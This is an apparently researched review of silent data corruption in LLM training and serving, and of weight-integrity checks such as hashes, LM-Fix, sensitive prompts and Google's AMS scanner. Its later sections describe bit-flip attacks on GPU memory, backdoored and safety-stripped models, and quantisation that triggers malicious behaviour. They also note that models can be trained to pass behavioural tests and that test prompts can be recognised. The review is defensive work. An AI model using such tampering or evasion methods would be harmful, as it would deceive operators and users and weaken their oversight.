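In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they made computation errors. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. They fixed the order of every operation so that healthy machines produced identical results and any difference had to come from the hardware.

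In the forward computation of attention, 13 of the 15 machines got fewer than one number in 60,000 wrong, while the worst got almost 3% wrong. Some of the wrong numbers were off by more than a hundred times the correct value. Even so, the errors had little effect on a single training step. The gradient, which the training program uses to update each weight, was never off by more than 5.1% of its size.

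Over many steps, the weights still drifted away from those on the healthy machine, although the training loss, the error measure engineers usually watch, looked the same. On one machine, the model showed no difference for 450 steps and then began to diverge quickly. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most machines, even though some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly start the divergence and that the training process itself then increases it.

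They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions. On one science test, the model trained on the healthy machine scored 83.8% and the model trained on one of the worst machines scored 87.1%, but the two disagreed on 15.6% of the answers. As a baseline, the researchers trained another model on healthy hardware with the examples in a different order, and it disagreed with the first healthy-machine model on 18.7% of the answers. In this case, the faulty hardware changed the model's answers no more than an ordinary change of random seed would.

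Training on a different set of questions went worse, and the loss jumped suddenly on three machines. Two of the models recovered. On the third machine, the jump came near the end of training, and the finished model answered none of the test questions correctly. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, similarly found that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training is.

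These machines had already failed a test, and each one trained a whole model alone. In a real cluster, a faulty machine would be one among thousands and might have passed every test so far.

### Finding a fault that comes and goes

Two studies from 2026 describe such faults at ByteDance. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared about a year later. Temperature, clock speed and memory-error counts looked the same as on healthy GPUs. Some GPUs made errors only on input values within a certain range. In one case, engineers restarted a training job ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss jumped in six of the runs at different steps, whereas a software bug would normally fail at the same step each time.

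Closer observation can hide a fault. When Zheng and colleagues recorded more of the intermediate results, two of the GPUs made fewer errors, probably because the recording changed the timing. Ma and colleagues saw something similar on one of their machines.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, therefore check the calculations during training itself. One of their checks uses a property of matrix multiplication. If $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then

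$$(AB)\,\mathbf{1} = A\,(B\,\mathbf{1})$$

The left side adds up each row of the product. The right side reaches the same totals by a much cheaper route. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the product add up to 41 and 93. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by these totals also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip returned 54 instead of 50, the product's second row would add up to 97 instead of 93, and the mismatch would reveal the error.

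Rounding also causes small mismatches. Ma and colleagues tried this kind of check on their faulty machines and found it unreliable. In a test with artificial errors, Lei and colleagues found that errors had to be about 10,000 times as large for BF16 totals to catch them as for FP32 totals. Their system uses FP32 totals and repeats any suspicious calculation during idle moments. It also compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice to save memory.

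In 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. The new system detected all eight faulty machines in a comparison with the manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours and detected two. The comparison favours the new system because the company had already removed the machines that its offline tests could catch.

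Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of their cases because error-correcting codes protect it, but Lei and colleagues found a memory fault that flipped a single bit without triggering that protection.

### Injected faults and their detection

Real faults are rare and hard to control, so other researchers create artificial ones by flipping bits. The effect depends on which bit flips. A BF16 number has a sign, seven bits for its digits and eight for its exponent, which sets its scale. A flip in the digits changes the number by at most half. A flip of exponent bit $j$, counting from 0, multiplies it by

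$$2^{2^j}\ \text{ if the bit was 0,}\qquad 2^{-2^j}\ \text{ if it was 1}$$

as long as the result is an ordinary finite number. For $j=3$, the number becomes 256 times as large or as small.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the final loss. Faults in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, did little lasting harm, while faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did much more. In every case, the weights moved away from those of the fault-free run, even when the loss stayed normal.

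The detector checks for a sudden jump in the size of the weight updates and repeats the step if it finds one. In the smallest model, faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, which increased perplexity by about 12%. With the detector, the loss returned to 3.50, and training took about 1% longer. The test favoured the detector because the researchers switched the faults off during the repeated step. They also injected far more faults than a real cluster would produce.

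Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that faults in the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Most other forward-pass faults caused a larger jump in the loss that then faded. Monitoring only the loss would therefore tend to miss the faults with the largest lasting effect.

Their system computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it checks whether the residual stream grows by an unusual amount on one worker compared with the others. The table shows the share of forward-pass faults it detected.

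| Numbers corrupted per fault | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |
| All faults | 71% | 63% |

In 1,628 steps without faults, there was one false alarm, or 0.06%. One event is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but a false alarm only requires repeating one step. Despite the missed faults, the final loss stayed very close to that of fault-free training, partly because of a separate safeguard for the backward pass. It multiplies all gradients by $2^{15}$ during the calculation and divides them again before the update. This scaling sets more of the exponent bits to 1, so a flip is more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it.

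Xia and colleagues also tested a version of the update-size detector from the earlier study. They measured a slowdown of 11% to 12%, not 1%, and found that the detector protected training less well than their own system. They were testing a competitor to that system, but their result suggests that the 1% figure may not hold in other set-ups.

Their faults were all momentary, whereas every fault that Lei and colleagues confirmed recurred on the same GPU. Repeating a calculation on a defective GPU still usually reveals an intermittent fault, but it would miss an error that the GPU makes the same way both times.

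Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit during each inference run of three models on 13 kinds of task. Average accuracy fell by up to 4.25 points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 points on tasks that require a written solution. These figures show that most single flips did not change whether the answer was correct, but they do not predict accuracy losses in practice, because real hardware causes far fewer than one flip per answer. Later layers often corrected errors from earlier ones, but errors in the last three or four layers were less likely to be corrected.

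A bit flip in a stored weight can do more harm than one in an activation, because the weight stays wrong for every later token. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, average accuracy was 42.4% without faults, 40.2% after an activation error while the model was processing the prompt, and 38.2% after a weight error at the same stage. Huang and colleagues also saw the DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese after some faults. A configuration error at Anthropic caused a similar symptom, so foreign characters in a reply do not prove that the hardware is faulty.

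### Rates and unnoticed incidents

The ByteDance figures amount to one detected incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. This is close to the estimate of one event every week or two that Ma and colleagues cite from Google's training of its Gemini models. They also cite six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

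These numbers measure different things. Meta counted interruptions, and in ByteDance's data only one incident in six was visible as a failure. All three numbers also include only the cases that somebody found. Lei and colleagues searched for missed cases by other means, found one, and accept that there may be more. Zheng and colleagues report that standard stress tests miss over 60% of defective GPUs, but that percentage covers only defects that were eventually found.

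Rates are even harder to establish for models in service. Anthropic's 16% is the share of requests that reached the wrong servers in one hour, and the company does not say how many answers were worse as a result. Operators also cannot easily check a suspicious answer by rerunning the request, because on most servers even a healthy system may produce different text the second time. Training engineers, by contrast, can replay a step and compare every bit.

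Anthropic relied heavily on complaints to find its own bugs, and people complain about faults they notice. The bug that put Thai characters into English replies lasted eight days. The routing bug, which had no such obvious sign and at first affected fewer than 1% of requests, lasted a month before engineers deployed a fix.

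## Deliberate exploitation and integrity checks

Someone with access to a model's weights can also change them on purpose, and a few chosen changes can do far more harm than many random ones. Huang and colleagues found that most random bit flips left a model's answers correct. But Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* describes a laboratory test in which a single flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

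Quantisation can also make a model behave differently from the version that people tested. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), an audit of public model files, notes that quantisation can even trigger malicious behaviour.

Finally, a copy someone else has uploaded may have lost its safety training. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories of models altered in this way. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) notes that altered models complied with 74% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

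### Checking the file

The strictest check is a cryptographic hash, a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing any bit of the file gives a different string. In the signing format of OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, a publisher lists the hash of every file in a model and digitally signs the whole list. Users who calculate the same hashes know they have the files the publisher signed.

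A hash of the weight file reveals every change to it, however small, without test questions or a judge. But once a server has copied the weights into GPU memory, they can change there while the file and its hash stay the same. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) warn of this gap between the time of checking and the time of use in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. Hashing a 100 GB model on a CPU can also take several minutes, which makes frequent checks impractical. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing on the GPU itself and arranging the hashes in a tree, where each one covers those below it. After a partial update, the software needs to recalculate only the affected branches.

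Servers also keep intermediate results in memory, such as the key and value vectors of prompts that many users share. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block of these results when the server stores it and again each time the server reuses it. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it.

Legitimate conversion causes a different problem, because a quantised file never has the same hash as the original. A volunteer who publishes a 4-bit copy can sign it, but the signature proves only who made it. To show that the copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

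Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 popular repositories of GGUF files, a common format for running models on personal computers, and found that none recorded enough information to do this. For 148 of them, the full-precision weights and any calibration data were available, but the software environment was not recorded.

The environment matters because conversions can differ even without tampering. When a processor multiplies two numbers and adds a third, it may round once or twice, depending on how the program was compiled. This can change the scale used for a block of weights. In one comparison, two programs that differed in this way produced files with different bytes but almost the same perplexity (10.750 and 10.744).

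Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight published files. They succeeded with one using only the information on the models' pages, and with seven when they also controlled the rounding and copied the number format of each weight matrix from the published file.

They also tried a statistical test that allows for differences not caused by tampering. It detected scattered tampering only above a certain amount and missed a targeted edit, so they recommend exact reproduction. Exact reproduction does not protect against original weights built to misbehave after quantisation, because the conversion itself involves no tampering.

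### Checking weights in memory

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks a running model by comparing its output with a stored reference. Before deployment, the operator runs the intact model on a fixed text and saves the numbers from its last layer, just before it selects a token. The software later runs the model on the same text and reports damage if any number differs from its saved value.

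This is much more sensitive than checking whether the answer changed, because it also detects flips that change the logits but not the chosen token.

Tahmasivand and colleagues tested ten models with between 1 and 30 billion weights, flipping one random bit at a time, 500,000 times per model. The table shows the range across models. The slowdown is from running a check after every user prompt.

| Length of fixed text (tokens) | Single flips detected | Slowdown |
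|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

With 200 tokens, the average detection rate was 94.7%, and it approached 100% when several bits flipped at once. The check also detected every variant of two published attacks, though it was tested against them on only one model. By storing extra data equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, the software can also repair up to 50 damaged weights per layer without reloading the model.

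An exact comparison works only if an undamaged model repeats its calculations exactly, so LM-Fix would report rounding differences from a change in batch size as damage. The paper gives no false-alarm rate. Operators could probably avoid the problem by running the check separately from other traffic, or with GPU routines that always add numbers in the same order.

### Are the missed flips harmless?

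Most of the flips that LM-Fix missed were in the least significant bits. In BF16, flipping the lowest bit changes a weight by at most 1/128, or 0.8%. Tahmasivand and colleagues measured perplexity with missed flips in place, found no meaningful change, and concluded that such flips are safe to ignore.

Perplexity is a weak integrity check. On a 10,000-token text, halving the probability of one token raises perplexity only from 10 to 10.0007, but that token could be the answer to a question.

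Perplexity can understate more severe damage too. *SANAI* (2026) describes a defence that stores error-correcting information inside the weights. In one test with an 8% rate of injected errors, it kept the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B at 8.32, compared with about a million without protection. But in some other runs, at an error rate of 6%, accuracy worsened faster than perplexity did.

The conclusion about LM-Fix is probably right anyway, at least for single random flips. A missed flip left the compared numbers exactly the same after 200 tokens, which is much stronger evidence than a stable perplexity. The gentlest 8-bit quantisation that Dutta and colleagues tested flipped fewer than 1% of exam answers, and a tiny change to one weight should flip far fewer. Counting changed tokens on prompts with narrow margins would test this directly.

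Tests with random flips are weaker evidence of how well LM-Fix would detect an attacker who chooses which bits to change. But an attacker limited to such small changes would probably need many of them, and LM-Fix detects multiple flips more reliably. Tahmasivand and colleagues acknowledge that some faults change content subtly, and suggest adding behavioural checks, such as questions with known answers.

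### Scanning for missing safety training

Checks that use hashes or stored outputs require a trusted original. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may not have one, and would expect its weights to differ from the base model's anyway. AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner), which Google released in April 2026, instead tests whether a model still separates harmful from harmless requests internally.

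The scanner runs pairs of prompts that differ only in whether their content is harmful. As with trait directions, it finds a direction in the activations that separates the two groups. The score is the distance between the groups' averages along that direction, measured in standard deviations (σ). If harmful prompts average 10, harmless ones average 2, and the standard deviation within each group is 2, the score is 4σ. The model generates no text, and a scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

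In Google's tests, ordinary chat models scored between 3.8σ and 8.4σ, and a base model without safety training scored 0.69σ. Storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits changed the score by less than 5%, so the scanner tolerates conversions that would change a hash.

The first version of the paper, *AMS* (2026), reported that three "uncensored" models scored only 1.1σ to 1.3σ. A later version, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), is much more cautious. Each of the 14 models was tested using thresholds set on the other 13. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%), but with so few models, its true accuracy could be between about 45% and 88%.

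The scores are also imprecise. Their 95% confidence intervals had a median width of 3.4σ, wider than the gap between the lowest-scoring chat model and the three uncensored ones.

The researchers then gave each model 20 harmful requests. Models with higher scores tended to comply less often, with a correlation of −0.546 (p = 0.043), so the score accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.423, and not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

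One altered model passed the scan with a score of 5.45σ. The first version of the paper suggested that the model's "uncensored" label might be wrong, but in the later test the model complied with 97% of the harmful requests. AMS can also compare a model's direction with a trusted original's, but this model's direction had not changed. The researchers conclude that activations alone cannot reveal this kind of modification.

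Here, a behavioural test of 20 requests revealed what AMS had missed. Google's arguments for AMS are still true: behavioural tests are slow, can't cover every kind of harm, and can be gamed by training a model to refuse the test prompts.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning data did not affect a model's text until it made up more than 7.5% of the examples, whereas a comparison of activations detected it at 1%. Ordinary test questions can also miss backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that accidental failures and malicious changes could produce similar behaviour.

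### Prompts designed to reveal changes

API users can't inspect weights or activations, but a model's owner can prepare prompts for them whose outputs are especially sensitive to changes in the model. *VerIDeep* (2018) proposed such "sensitive samples" for earlier neural networks, and *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models.

Their software starts with ordinary text and alters it to make the activation vector $h$ that enters the last layer as long as possible. If tampering changes that layer's weights by $\Delta W$, the layer's output changes by

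$$\Delta z = \Delta W\,h$$

so doubling the length of $h$ without changing its direction doubles the effect. The owner records the 50 most likely first tokens of the reply. If the API returns any other token, the test reports tampering. Border inputs serve a similar purpose, but an outsider can find them by trial and error, whereas this method needs the weights.

Bai and colleagues tested five models with up to 8 billion weights. A single prompt detected between 43.4% and 100% of the changes, depending on the model and the type of change, and five prompts detected at least 99.2%. The lowest single-prompt rate, 43.4%, was for an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B. Five independent prompts with that rate would detect the copy 94.2% of the time. The actual rate was 99.4%, probably because the software chooses prompts that differ from each other.

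This is a strong result for 8-bit copies, which other tests often miss. *Broken on Arrival* cites a study that found that checks based on a model's output don't reliably detect quantised substitutes. But the test reports both 8-bit copies and backdoors as tampering, without distinguishing between them.

The test can also raise false alarms if the provider samples from a wider range of tokens than the owner recorded. When the researchers allowed 100 candidates instead of 50, the false-alarm rate was 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five. The lower rate with five prompts is odd, because any one of them can trigger the alarm.

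A dishonest provider could also recognise these prompts easily, a problem that Zhu and colleagues tried to avoid by using ordinary user questions. Ordinary text in the study had a perplexity of about 20, while the altered prompts averaged 5.6 million. Making the prompts look more natural reduced perplexity to 66, but it also reduced detection to 27.6% with one prompt and 93.4% with five. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) proves for image classifiers that the more sensitive such inputs are compared with ordinary ones, the easier they are to recognise as tests.

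### How likely is tampering outside the laboratory?

Changing weights in a server's memory takes unusual access. OffSeq's *Three Rowhammer attacks targeting GDDR6*, an automated summary of a post by the security company Kaspersky, describes the attacks as a theoretical risk to cloud providers that rent out GPUs. It reports no known use outside research. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite an experiment in which each useful bit flip took about 30 hours per memory bank, so a check every few minutes would leave an attacker little time.

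ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) lists error-correcting memory as a mitigation, though Tahmasivand and colleagues note that researchers have bypassed this protection in some systems. According to Heise's *GPUBreach*, Google paid the researchers behind one of the attacks $600, compared with as much as $43,000 for some serious flaws in its Chrome browser. Heise takes this as a sign that Google does not see the danger as great.

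In these demonstrations, accuracy fell from 80% to almost nothing, which a few test questions would reveal. Victims might never notice subtler changes, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence that those have not happened.

Distributing an altered model file requires much less access, because anyone can upload one. Such files are common. The radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models whose ability to refuse had been removed with one method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identifies more than 11,000 uncensored models and cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly use such models to run malicious services.

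Many of these models are openly labelled, so people who download them usually know what they are getting. Cases of deception are harder to count, although Spoczynski and Melara refer to incidents involving backdoored models and compromised repositories. For quantisation that triggers malicious behaviour, *Broken on Arrival* cites research demonstrations rather than real incidents.
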